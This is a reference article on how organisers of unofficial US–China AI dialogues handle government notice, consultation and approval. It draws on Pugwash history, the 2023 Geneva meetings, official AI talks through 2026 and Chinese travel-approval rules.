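# Managing government awareness of Track II and Track 1.5 AI talks

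## What unofficial AI talks are and how governments are connected to them

Scholars, retired officials and company staff from rival states meet, usually in private, to discuss issues on which their governments disagree, which now include artificial intelligence. Since 2019, Americans and Chinese with no authority to negotiate have met to discuss AI in national security, and since 2023 scientists from both countries have met to discuss how people might lose control of advanced AI systems.

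Unofficial AI talks can achieve little if officials never hear what the participants said. But if officials are too closely involved, participants may fall back on national positions, and the meeting becomes a poor substitute for a negotiation. Organisers therefore have to decide whom to tell beforehand, whose permission to seek, which officials to admit and what to report to them afterwards.

### Track I, Track II and Track 1.5

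The terms "Track One" and "Track Two" go back to a 1981 article in the magazine *Foreign Policy* by Joseph Montville, a US Foreign Service officer. Track One was the work of professional diplomats. Montville defined Track Two as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations", intended to develop strategies, influence public opinion and organise people and resources in ways that might help settle the conflict. *Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012) traces the practice back to well before it had a name. The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, began in 1957, and the Dartmouth Conferences between Americans and Soviets followed in 1960. Even the early unofficial talks had links to government, as the Dartmouth organisers chose participants partly for their political credibility with the administration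 of the day.

In current use, Track I means official talks between people authorised to speak for their governments. Track II means unofficial talks between people who hold no government post or mandate. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials meet with private experts, usually in a personal capacity, on the understanding that what they say does not commit their governments.

The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) distinguishes the formats in the same way and sees different strengths in the two unofficial ones. Officials at a Track 1.5 meeting can go beyond their talking points and get reactions to a policy idea before it enters the official process. A Track II meeting, with no officials present, can be more open and is more likely to get past an impasse. USIP thinks both work best when they have some connection to formal policymaking. Fraser, drawing on the Canadian scholar Peter Jones,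 warns that a Track II process can also get so close to Track I that it loses the independence that made it useful.

These definitions sort people by the posts they hold, which leaves the borders between the tracks unclear. Fraser's account of Track 1.5 covers officials who attend privately and also private individuals who take part "under something approaching 'instructions' from their respective governments", a phrase he takes from Jones. On this account, a meeting with no officials can be more closely tied to a government than one with several.

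Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank) for organisers of such talks, they argue that the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies and is more involved in developing advanced AI. They cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which builds frontier models with central and municipal government money and arguably has no American equivalent. They do not conclude that organisers should exclude such people. Soviet scientists at Pugwash also had closer government ties than the Americans did, and the conferences still went ahead. But the difference may limit what Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret it.

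American delegations are tied to government in a different way, because they often include people who have recently left it. One former senior official told DefenseScoop (2024) that the good Track II dialogues are connected to Track I through such people, who can talk to their old colleagues. Talks that include a retired general still meet the definition of Track II, because the general has no government mandate, but officials may learn more from the general than from a junior diplomat taking notes.

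### Six levels of official involvement

Since the track numbers leave so much out, it helps to ask separately what a government does about a given meeting. The answers fall into a rough order:

1. Unaware: the government does not know about the meeting and does nothing.
2. Informed: officials receive notice that the meeting will happen, but neither approve it nor shape it.
3. Consulted: officials talk to the organisers beforehand about the agenda and pass on their concerns.
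4. Observing: the government sends an official who listens, and perhaps answers questions of fact, without joining the discussion as a party.
5. Attending in personal capacity: serving officials join the discussion on the understanding that they do not commit the government.
6. Instructing participants: the government tells people in the room, who may hold no office at all, what to say or what to find out.

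This ordering is a tool for comparing the cases in this reference, not an established scale. It ranks governments by their likely influence on the conversation, not their visibility, so the top level can apply to a government with no officials present. The level for a single meeting can differ between governments and between departments of the same government. Beijing might instruct its participants while Washington has only been told about the meeting, and one department in Washington might know of a meeting that another has never heard of. Permission is separate from these levels, because a ministry can insist on approving a scholar's trip and then take no interest in what the scholar says there.

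### The main AI dialogues

The longest-running dialogue described here is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. They have held Track II talks on AI in national security since October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense for policy, introduced the public event at which Brookings gave this history. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) records that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. The talks' most tangible product is a glossary of American and Chinese definitions for AI terms in national security. The two sides published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China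 Cooperation*. The glossary is a modest output for more than six years of talks, though such work may also survive periods of poor relations. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest and explicitly not to mutual trust.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists, mostly to discuss catastrophic risks. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in October 2023, and the Safe AI Forum supports the series. China Focus lists five sessions, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants issue joint statements under their own names. The series does not fit neatly into one track. According to IDAIS, the scientists at the Beijing session in March 2024 held discussions on the first day and took the resulting statement to senior Chinese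 officials on the second. The signatories of the Venice statement that September included an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit that has taken part in policy exchanges since 1972, runs several Track II dialogues, one of them on the digital economy. Its incoming president, Sarah Beran, was the top China official on the National Security Council under President Biden. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she said that no topic is more important for the two countries to discuss, but that few are harder, because each side fears the other will use AI against it.

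The Asia Society, a New York non-profit, conducts a Track 1.5 dialogue with the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party, which handles the party's foreign relations. Technology is one subject among several. In January 2024 the department's minister, Liu Jianchao, led a delegation of party and government officials to a closed-door session in New York, according to Asia Society (2024). Chinese state media also use the term "Track 1.5 dialogue", according to Cai in the South China Morning Post, who cites a Xinhua report of an online session. A minister leading a delegation can barely be said to act in a personal capacity, so on the Chinese side the dialogue is close to official diplomacy, although the American host is private.

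The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, also has an economic dialogue that covers AI. Its China specialist, Scott Kennedy, told NPR that such talks need some government support on both sides to work.

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column of 10 September 2026, has the latest available count, a dozen Track 1.5 and Track II discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. This is probably a count of dialogue series rather than single meetings, because the International Dialogues account for five meetings, Brookings and Tsinghua meet regularly, and the technology scholar Samm Sacks told NPR that she had joined several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone. Any count would miss private meetings that nobody announces.

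### Official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Meanwhile the official channel has opened, closed and opened again:

- May 2024: American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the US side, according to Project Syndicate.
- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
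- 13–15 May 2026: President Trump visited Beijing, and he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. This promised to end a two-year freeze, as the research group Concordia AI noted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported.
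- 20 September 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls stayed off the table, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.
- 23–25 September 2026: during Xi's state visit to Washington the two sides agreed to establish the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November for the next round. The White House, which prefers the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", also said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported.
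- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate session. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the trip, Bessent had spoken of a dialogue in Shenzhen that would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel. The Reuters story on his return, published by AsiaOne, does not mention one. Talks in this channel have been delayed before. In May, Bessent expected them within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen.

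The US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risks for 28 months, from May 2024 to September 2026, so experts from the two countries who wanted to discuss those risks had to do so unofficially. Technology and security officials led the American delegation in 2024, but the September 2026 session took place within the trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Organisers who still relied on their 2024 government contacts could easily have been informing the wrong offices by then.

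### Secrecy towards the public and towards governments

Most of these meetings are quiet. Organisers may keep a meeting out of the newspapers while officials in both capitals know who is going, or they may try to keep it from the officials too.

Guest and colleagues treat the two separately. They favour considerable discretion towards the public and recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They are undecided on whether to conceal the guest list. Concealment lowers the political risk of attending and keeps a controversial guest from hurting a proposal by association, but it also denies participants credit for attending and can make the event look less credible. They suggest publishing only some of the names as one compromise.

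They take a firmer line on governments, from which they think organisers neither can nor should hide participants' identities. They state this in a footnote without arguing for it, but they partly support it elsewhere in the guide by warning that officials may see such meetings as unauthorised attempts to influence foreign policy and react badly. A government that finds out late has more reason to react that way. Their view deserves some weight, but it is a judgement rather than a finding. The three say they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues when they wrote, and much of the literature they drew on concerns violent conflicts. Heide also co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which supports the International Dialogues. If they are right, a government at the "unaware" level has probably just not been paying attention.

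A government that is well informed about unofficial talks may still want the public to know little about them. Guest and colleagues cite President Johnson's administration, which knew well what Pugwash was but kept its distance because it feared attacks for dealing with communist stooges.

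## Telling a government that does not require permission

An organiser in the United States or Britain can generally invite Chinese experts to a private meeting without government permission, although Americans must not violate the Logan Act, the US law against unauthorised negotiation with foreign governments. Chinese participants, however, often need clearance from their own officials.

The Western organiser still has to decide how much to involve officials beforehand. The organiser can give notice that the meeting will happen, ask officials for comments on the agenda, or ask whether they object. All three could be called "keeping the government informed", but they give officials very different amounts of power over the meeting.

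### Notice, comments and no-objection requests

Giving notice takes the least effort. The organiser tells an official the dates, the subject and perhaps the participants' names, and does not ask for a reply. Officials then cannot complain that the meeting took them by surprise. They also have time to check whether it clashes with their plans, prepare an answer for journalists and ask for a debrief.

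The organiser keeps control of the meeting, but a list of participants is useful to a government because officials can use it to approach them directly, without involving the organiser. Before the 1963 Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik, the British Foreign Office asked for the names of the American delegates and whether the Americans had planned to plant official views at the meeting. The historian Paul Rubinson describes the exchange in a chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020).

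Asking officials for comments goes further than informing them. A pre-brief, such as the Pentagon one before the AI talks in Thailand in May 2024, lets an organiser learn what worries officials and which questions they want explored. The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued for this kind of contact in a January 1965 letter to Bernard Feld, a leader of the American Pugwash group. Weinberg thought the conferences were most useful as "informal sounding boards" for ideas that the State Department was discussing but had not adopted. An organiser can hardly know what those ideas are without talking to the department.

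Officials benefit too, because they are short of time. R. David Edelman, a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue who used to work in government, told Brookings that officials cannot sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every issue, so they rely on outside experts to do both.

An organiser who tells the government gives up some freedom, because officials will probably resent having their advice ignored more than never being asked for it. Contact with officials can also make other participants suspicious. Rubinson found that senior British members of Pugwash thought the American group was vulnerable to manipulation by Washington. When the leadership discussed starting a journal in 1962, its publicity officer, Wayland Young, asked whether an American publisher would be more open to political pressure than a British one.

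A no-objection request offers the most protection if the answer is favourable, since officials who have said they do not object will find it awkward to complain afterwards. But it also gives them a veto they do not have by law. The official who receives the request has little reason to say yes in writing, because the letter could be used to blame them if the meeting goes badly, while somebody else will get the credit if it goes well. A cautious official may therefore delay, pass the question to another office or object.

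If officials do not reply to a request, the organiser is worse off than if they had simply given notice, because going ahead then looks like defiance. The organiser can reduce this problem by saying that the meeting will take place on a certain date and inviting officials to raise concerns before then. This is close to notice, and it leaves the decision with the organiser.

For most private meetings, it seems sensible to notify the government and offer to talk by default. Asking for comments makes sense when the organiser wants officials to use the results and is willing to change the agenda. A no-objection request is hard to justify unless the meeting depends on something the government controls, such as visas.

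### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In Geneva in July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met AI experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. The public learned of them from a Financial Times report on 11 January 2024.

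Participants discussed the risks of AI, investment in safety research, technical cooperation and policy proposals. Salman Shaikh, the group's founder, told the newspaper that he had seen an opportunity to bring together key American and Chinese actors (Cohen, 2024, *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*). One attendee thought that nobody could set international standards on AI safety without agreement among the people in the room, and that others would follow more easily if this group agreed.

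This slightly overstates the range of participants. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of the largest Chinese AI developers, did not take part. Google DeepMind was also absent, although the organisers had briefed it, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024).

Cohen also repeats the newspaper's report that the talks influenced discussions around the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November, but does not explain how. The link to the summit may be one reason the organisers had an interest in telling the British government. Participants planned more meetings, on technical ways to align AI systems with the laws and norms of each society.

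The evidence for what the governments knew comes from a single negotiator, who attended the meetings and declined to be named. According to Cohen, this person told the Financial Times that the White House was aware of the planning. *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, in the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that the organisers went ahead after briefing White House, British and Chinese officials. These claims differ slightly, because officials can become aware of a meeting without a briefing from its organisers. Both accounts indicate that the governments knew about the meetings, but neither reports that the governments approved of them. This is the "informed" level in the previous section's ordering of official involvement.

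Some other retellings of the same report made stronger claims about the governments' involvement. The newsletter Ben's Bites got the year wrong but claimed only that officials "knew about the organization" of the meetings. Firstpost, an Indian news site, wrote that the meetings "received support from the White House" and from British and Chinese officials, and attributed this to the same anonymous negotiator. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024), an automatically generated item, said the meetings took place with the "knowledge and approval" of all three governments, then reported in the next sentence that the White House had declined to comment.

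None of these outlets cites new evidence to justify the stronger words. Firstpost's own article reports that Google DeepMind also knew about the meetings and chose not to come, so knowing about them does not imply support.

The official comments journalists did get were easy to misread in the same way. Il Sole 24 Ore quoted the Chinese embassy in London as saying that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance and develop norms "based on broad consensus". This general position would fit almost any meeting on the subject, and it does not mention Geneva. Later that month Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, called safe and effective technology "a good place for collaboration" in a Financial Times interview that Today in the Markets reposted. She was encouraging cooperation on the topic without endorsing the two private meetings about it.

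If readers mistake notification for endorsement, officials who only received a message will seem to have approved the meeting, and they may be warier of the next organiser who contacts them. Participants from the other country may also wonder whether the Americans are carrying a message from the White House. Organisers can lower this risk by agreeing on wording with officials in advance, such as "We informed the government and did not seek its approval."

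Notifying the governments also did little for the talks' public reputation. The Financial Times itself later called them "covert meetings", and Cohen's article for the Daily Caller News Foundation, an American conservative outlet, described Tsinghua as "CCP-backed". The organisers had kept the meetings secret from the public but apparently not from the governments, a difference readers could easily miss.

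### How governments respond

A government that receives notice often does nothing visible. The White House, for example, refused to comment on the Geneva talks, although its officials may have said more in private. Silence lets a meeting go ahead and leaves officials free to use the results or ignore them, but the organiser cannot tell whether they tacitly approved or never read the notice.

Open encouragement is more useful, but it can create an expectation that is hard to keep meeting. President Kennedy sent greetings to the Pugwash conferences, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, was a Pugwash veteran. After the 1960 conference in Moscow, Wiesner had reported directly to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a nuclear test ban. President Johnson sent greetings to the conference in India in early 1964, but then stopped. By the following spring,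 Joseph Rotblat, one of the organisation's leaders, feared that people would take another conference without a message as a sign that the American establishment had withdrawn its support.

Officials may also try to steer a meeting. In 1963 the Kennedy administration, though friendly, hoped that the scientists at Dubrovnik would drop disarmament and discuss "non-controversial subjects" such as cooperation on development in poor countries. The steering became harsher under Johnson. Feld routinely sent conference papers and statements to the State Department, which reacted badly to those from the September 1964 conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia. A press release had mentioned that one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a multilateral nuclear force within NATO. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, replied that the statement served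 Soviet propaganda and made officials doubt that the exercise was useful. The department also considered cutting off funds.

Feld first called Thompson's criticism unfair, but then tried to address it. At the next conference, in Venice in 1965, he took what he described as more of an "establishment" attitude than he normally would have, because he believed that many people in Washington saw the meeting as a test. Thompson complained again. The 1966 conference in Addis Ababa discussed science in developing countries, very close to the subject officials had preferred three years earlier, but Johnson still did not send a greeting. Feld wrote to the State Department that a message would have been highly appropriate. This suggests that an organiser who accepts steering should not count on anything in return, though Rubinson does not present it as a lesson for organisers.

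When foreign participants need visas, a government can stop a meeting as well as influence it. In early 2017 the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York non-profit, arranged talks between North Korean officials and former American officials. Choe Son-hui, head of the American affairs bureau in North Korea's foreign ministry, was to lead a delegation of six. The Diplomat's *Planned New York Talks Between North Korean and Former US Officials* (2017) names the American participants as Robert Gallucci, who had led US negotiations in the 1994 nuclear crisis, and Victor Cha, a former White House director for Asian affairs. The talks were Track 1.5 because the North Koreans were serving officials.

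The talks were due to start in New York on 1 March. The Trump administration approved the plans on Friday 24 February but withdrew its approval for the visas within hours, two of the intended participants told The New York Times for *Trump Administration Cancels Back-Channel Talks With North Korea* (2017). The administration did not make its reasons clear. The Independent's *Trump administration meeting with North Korean diplomat cancelled* mentions a North Korean missile test on 12 February and the murder of Kim Jong-un's half-brother in Malaysia the next day as possible causes. Both happened well before the administration approved the plans, so they do not fully explain the reversal.

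Private Americans did not need permission to talk to Choe, but a meeting on American soil needed what NK News called Washington's "tacit approval". The North Koreans could not enter without visas, so the government could veto the meeting. Choe had met former US officials in Geneva the previous November, and The Diplomat pointed out that such talks could continue outside the United States.

The United States refused the French scientist Michel Magat a visa in 1952 over his "pacifist activities". In 1958 American officials delayed another visa until it was too late for him to travel to a radiation conference in Vermont. Magat asked the Pugwash organisers whether they should hold international conferences in America at all. They held two there in 1961 and did not return until 1970.

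Holding AI talks in a third country, such as Switzerland or Singapore, has a practical advantage besides the neutrality that organisers usually mention. Participants do not need US visas, although the host country's entry rules still apply.

The 2017 case also ended in a public disavowal. A State Department official told reporters that the US government "had no plans to engage in track two talks". Governments by definition do not take part in Track II talks, so the statement could be accurate even though, by the participants' account, the same government had approved the visas that week. The organisers would have found it hard to contradict.

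A government may prepare to disown a meeting before it starts. In 1965 the British Foreign Office learned that the State Department sent no official representative to Pugwash conferences so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions of a particularly unsatisfactory meeting", but that it did "discreetly" brief the American participants. Organisers therefore cannot assume that a government has no interest in a meeting because it sends no officials.

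### Why officials keep their distance, and the risk of not telling them

Johnson's treatment of Pugwash shows what officials may fear from associating too closely with unofficial talks. In September 1964 Wiesner and the biochemist Paul Doty cabled McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, from Karlovy Vary to ask for a presidential greeting. Bundy replied that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of a "repeated official blessing from on high". The real reason was in a handwritten note to Bundy, in which a State Department official warned that a message might harm the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery".

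The critic they had in mind was probably Thomas Dodd, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. In 1961 Dodd's Internal Security Subcommittee had published a staff analysis that portrayed the conferences as a tool of Soviet propaganda and the American participants as dupes. Johnson later said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being soft on communism.

Rubinson doubts that the danger in 1964 was real. The Congressional Record contains no comments on Pugwash for that year or the year before, and Johnson won the election in a landslide. Fear of Dodd was also not the only motive, since Johnson did not want scientists to shape national security policy, and many of them went on to oppose his war in Vietnam. This makes little difference to an organiser, because an official who expects trouble will keep away whether or not the fear is well founded.

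Under the Johnson administration, the State Department received the conference papers, argued about them with Feld and briefed the people who attended, but the White House avoided any public sign of approval. This is a strong reason to notify officials quietly and not ask them for a greeting or a quotation. Some officials may prefer not to be told at all, because once they know, they can be asked why they did not act. For them, a no-objection request is the most unwelcome message, and a short note that needs no answer is much easier to accept.

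Saying nothing is also risky, since officials who first read about a meeting in a newspaper may take it for freelance diplomacy. Guest and colleagues think participants' careers or credibility could suffer if outsiders believe the participants have dealt improperly with an adversary. In AI safety, this would weaken the people who care most about the subject.

The guide suggests inviting people from third countries, so that a meeting looks less like a private US–China negotiation, and pointing out that rivals have often cooperated to reduce shared risks. It describes the backlash as a possible harm but does not document a case from AI. It also does not discuss a drawback of inviting people from third countries, which is that the organiser may need to tell another government for each nationality added.

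An organiser who notifies the executive branch can still face trouble from other parts of government. Senator Dodd attacked Pugwash while the White House was on good terms with it. If the organiser gives notice quietly, someone in government will know what the meeting was for, but that person may not be willing to say so in public when a senator asks.

### The Trump administration and unofficial AI talks

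The current US administration has said far more about its official AI channel with China than about private dialogues, so its attitude to Track II has to be inferred from its general position and from the meetings that have gone ahead.

In 2025 the U.S. administration opposed global governance of AI but apparently still accepted private talks between Americans and Chinese. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, as China Focus reported. A month later the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held a four-day Track II dialogue in Beijing with the China-U.S. Green Fund. It was the eighth in the series, and former American officials attended, according to the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital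 Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The agenda included semiconductors, one of the most contentious subjects between the two governments.

The committee whose North Korean talks collapsed in 2017 also held its annual US–China Track II in May 2026, just before Trump's visit to Beijing (Thornton and Sparkman 2026, *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*). These meetings show that the administration tolerates unofficial contact with China. They are weaker evidence that it supports such contact, particularly the Beijing meeting, for which the Chinese participants did not need American visas.

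Official interest in talking to China about AI rose sharply that spring. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report, describes a "surprise reversal" by an administration that had been eager for technological supremacy. The reversal came because Washington and Beijing were both alarmed by Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. Before the summit, US officials told reporters they wanted to see whether the two countries should establish a channel on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). The officials were talking about contact between governments, and reading their remarks as support for private dialogues would repeat the mistake made about Geneva.

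The change may still have helped organisers with recruitment. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* quoted the view that it had become "increasingly difficult" to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI, but that a positive signal from the summit could change this. If that is right, the administration had been influencing unofficial talks without refusing anyone a visa, because people were guessing how Washington would react. They were probably also worried about Congress, where some members were pushing for sweeping new limits on China at the same time.

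Organisers may also have trouble reaching the right people. China Focus argues that the researchers who join Track II dialogues and the policy professionals who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate circles. It says the think tanks with the most influence on US AI policy focus on security competition and keeping America's technological lead. An organiser who relies on a participant's former colleagues to inform the government could miss the officials who now matter. Ryan Hass of Brookings says he heard scepticism about Track II both while working on China policy in government and after leaving, so a sceptical response may have little to do with the current administration.

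An organiser who asked Washington for comments in late 2026 would probably hear a lot about cyber attacks. Hass named AI-enabled threats to critical infrastructure as the most pressing issue for the official talks, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Bessent had warned that AI could be used to launch attacks. Now that the governments have their own channel, officials have more reason to want notice of private talks. A private proposal for an incident hotline could confuse the Chinese side if it arrives in the same week as an official American one.

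## Getting approval where the state requires it

A Chinese professor invited to an AI dialogue abroad usually needs permission to accept. This process is called *shenpi* ("review and approval"). *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges* (Zhang, 2022), a study for the LeidenAsiaCentre in the Netherlands, describes it as common practice across Chinese institutions. Staff apply to their employer's international office, and sometimes to a government authority, for each activity with foreign partners.

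Universities publish many of these rules, but there is little evidence of how officials apply them. Public accounts of the AI dialogues do not explain how any Chinese participant obtained clearance, so organisers have to work from the general rules on academic travel and conferences.

### Travelling abroad from a public university

The University of Shanghai for Science and Technology's *上海理工大学教职工因公临时出国(境)管理办法* (2025), its regulation on official trips of up to 90 days, sets out the whole process:

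1. At the end of each year, the scholar's department submits a travel plan and budget for the next year. In principle, staff may not make trips that are missing from the plan.
2. The foreign host sends an invitation letter directly, not through an agency. The letter gives the scholar's name and position, the purpose and dates of the trip, and who will pay.
3. At least eight weeks before departure, the scholar applies within the university. The head of department reviews the trip, the personnel office vets the traveller, and the international exchange office handles the file.
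4. The university posts the details internally for at least five working days.
5. The foreign affairs office of the Shanghai city government approves or refuses the trip.
6. The scholar receives a briefing on conduct abroad and travels on an official passport, which goes back to the university within seven working days of return.

The internal posting makes it harder to keep a dialogue confidential. An organiser may promise not to publish the guest list, but the scholar's colleagues can still read the invitation letter, the itinerary and a description of the host.

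Annual planning makes it hard for scholars to attend a meeting called in response to a new AI model or an accident, because the trip will not be in the plan made the year before. The university makes an exception for urgent trips that it or a higher authority assigns, so the scholars who can come at short notice are more likely to be people their superiors want to send.

Companies and other interested organisations may not fund a trip in any form. It is unclear whether this covers a foreign think tank that pays for flights, but an organiser with corporate sponsors should probably ask first. Zhang adds that in 2015 the education ministry barred Chinese institutions from accepting invitations from foreign embassies in China. An embassy that wants to help with a Track 1.5 meeting should therefore have someone else send the invitation.

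The same 2015 notice capped groups at six people and single-country visits at five days. Zhang traces these limits to Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption and waste, and warns against reading them as a sign that Beijing wants less academic exchange.

Who makes the final decision depends on the employer. According to the British Council, guidance from 2016 let universities and research institutes set their own plans for academic travel without government approval for each trip. In 2019 the education ministry gave 49 leading universities further approval powers (Zhang puts the number at 75). Wuhan University is one such university. Under its *武汉大学因公临时出国（境）审批与管理办法* (2019), it approves trips itself, with a separate filing for staff with access to secrets. The Shanghai university still needs the city's consent. Two scholars invited to the same meeting may be waiting for different offices,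 and the one whose university decides will not necessarily hear sooner. Zhang notes that some university administrators see the bureaucracy as protection against risk.

It is also unclear whether a private policy dialogue counts as academic travel. China University of Petroleum (Beijing)'s *加强和改进教学科研人员因公临时出国工作实施细则* (2017) includes research, academic visits and important academic conferences but excludes general exchanges between institutions, and unofficial diplomacy could be classed as either. The classification matters because the Shanghai university limits group size and length of stay on administrative trips.

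Online meetings can also require approval. Since 2020 many universities have required staff to apply 15 days before joining a foreign webinar and three months before organising one. Zhang found almost identical wording in the rules of universities in different parts of the country, which suggests central coordination, but found no published government order. Michigan Public (2022) reported that universities did not enforce the rule widely until early 2022, when it kept some scholars out of an Asian studies conference.

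### Think tanks and retired officials

Brookings' partner, the Center for International Security and Strategy, belongs to Tsinghua, so university rules presumably apply to its staff. Less is publicly known about the rules for think tanks under a ministry or the party. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research body, seems able to approve its own researchers' foreign contacts, according to Zhang.

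Researchers at such institutes get mixed messages. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, gave think tanks a role in public diplomacy and promised simpler rules for exchanges with foreign experts. But in 2014 the party's disciplinary body had accused the Academy of "being ideologically infiltrated by foreign powers". A researcher there can reasonably think that talking to Americans is part of the job and that doing so could put the job at risk.

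Retirement does not always free officials from travel controls. In some Chinese cities, retired public employees wait years to get their travel documents back, according to Newser's *China Restricts Overseas Trips for Government Employees* (2025), which summarises a New York Times report. This is weak evidence of how a retired vice-minister would be treated if the foreign ministry wanted them at a dialogue. Dongshu Liu, who studies China's civil service at City University of Hong Kong, told the Deccan Herald that many restrictions on public employees probably did not come from a clear central mandate. If so, a retired official's home city may affect their ability to travel as much as their former rank does.

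A current affiliation can help retirees. China University of Petroleum, for example, treats retirees as research staff if it has rehired them and they are still working on an unfinished project. If the meeting is held in China, Chinese participants don't have to leave the country. Former Chinese officials took part in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dialogue in Beijing in October 2025.

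### AI companies since 2025

Staff of private AI companies used to be easier to invite than public employees, at least on paper. This changed in 2025 and 2026.

At the end of February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) gives two reasons from that report: the travellers might reveal confidential information, or the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. The precedent was Canada's 2018 arrest of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at American request. Officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai issued the warning as advice, not a formal ban, according to GZERO Media (2025).

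An organiser could respond to that advice by meeting in Singapore instead of San Francisco. By May 2026 changing the venue was no longer enough. Government agencies had begun to require leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any overseas travel, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Beijing planned to expand the list of people affected, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

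These reports rely on anonymous sources, and no agency appears to have published the requirement. So an organiser cannot look up who is on the list, which office decides or how long a decision takes.

State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026, is a separate measure. It allows central government departments to impose exit bans on citizens who have broken export-control or similar rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Song and Guan (2026) stress that the order creates no general exit permit, and that the authorities may not stop people from leaving solely because of their job or employer, in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

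*出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from the Japanese export-control body CISTEC, interprets the order more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans on people who may endanger national security, whether or not they have broken an export rule. The wording of the clause supports the lawyers' narrower reading. But they also point out that an older law already allows bans on anyone whose departure may endanger national security or interests, so the government does not need the wider reading to impose such bans. CISTEC itself cites reports that the authorities stopped the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving in March 2026, during the company's sale to Meta and six months before the order took effect.

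Song and Guan also distinguish an employer's approval from an exit ban. Skipping the employer's procedure is generally an internal disciplinary matter, but a scholar with every signature can still be subject to an exit ban. If a participant tells an organiser they have permission, that is a good sign, but it does not guarantee that they can leave the country.

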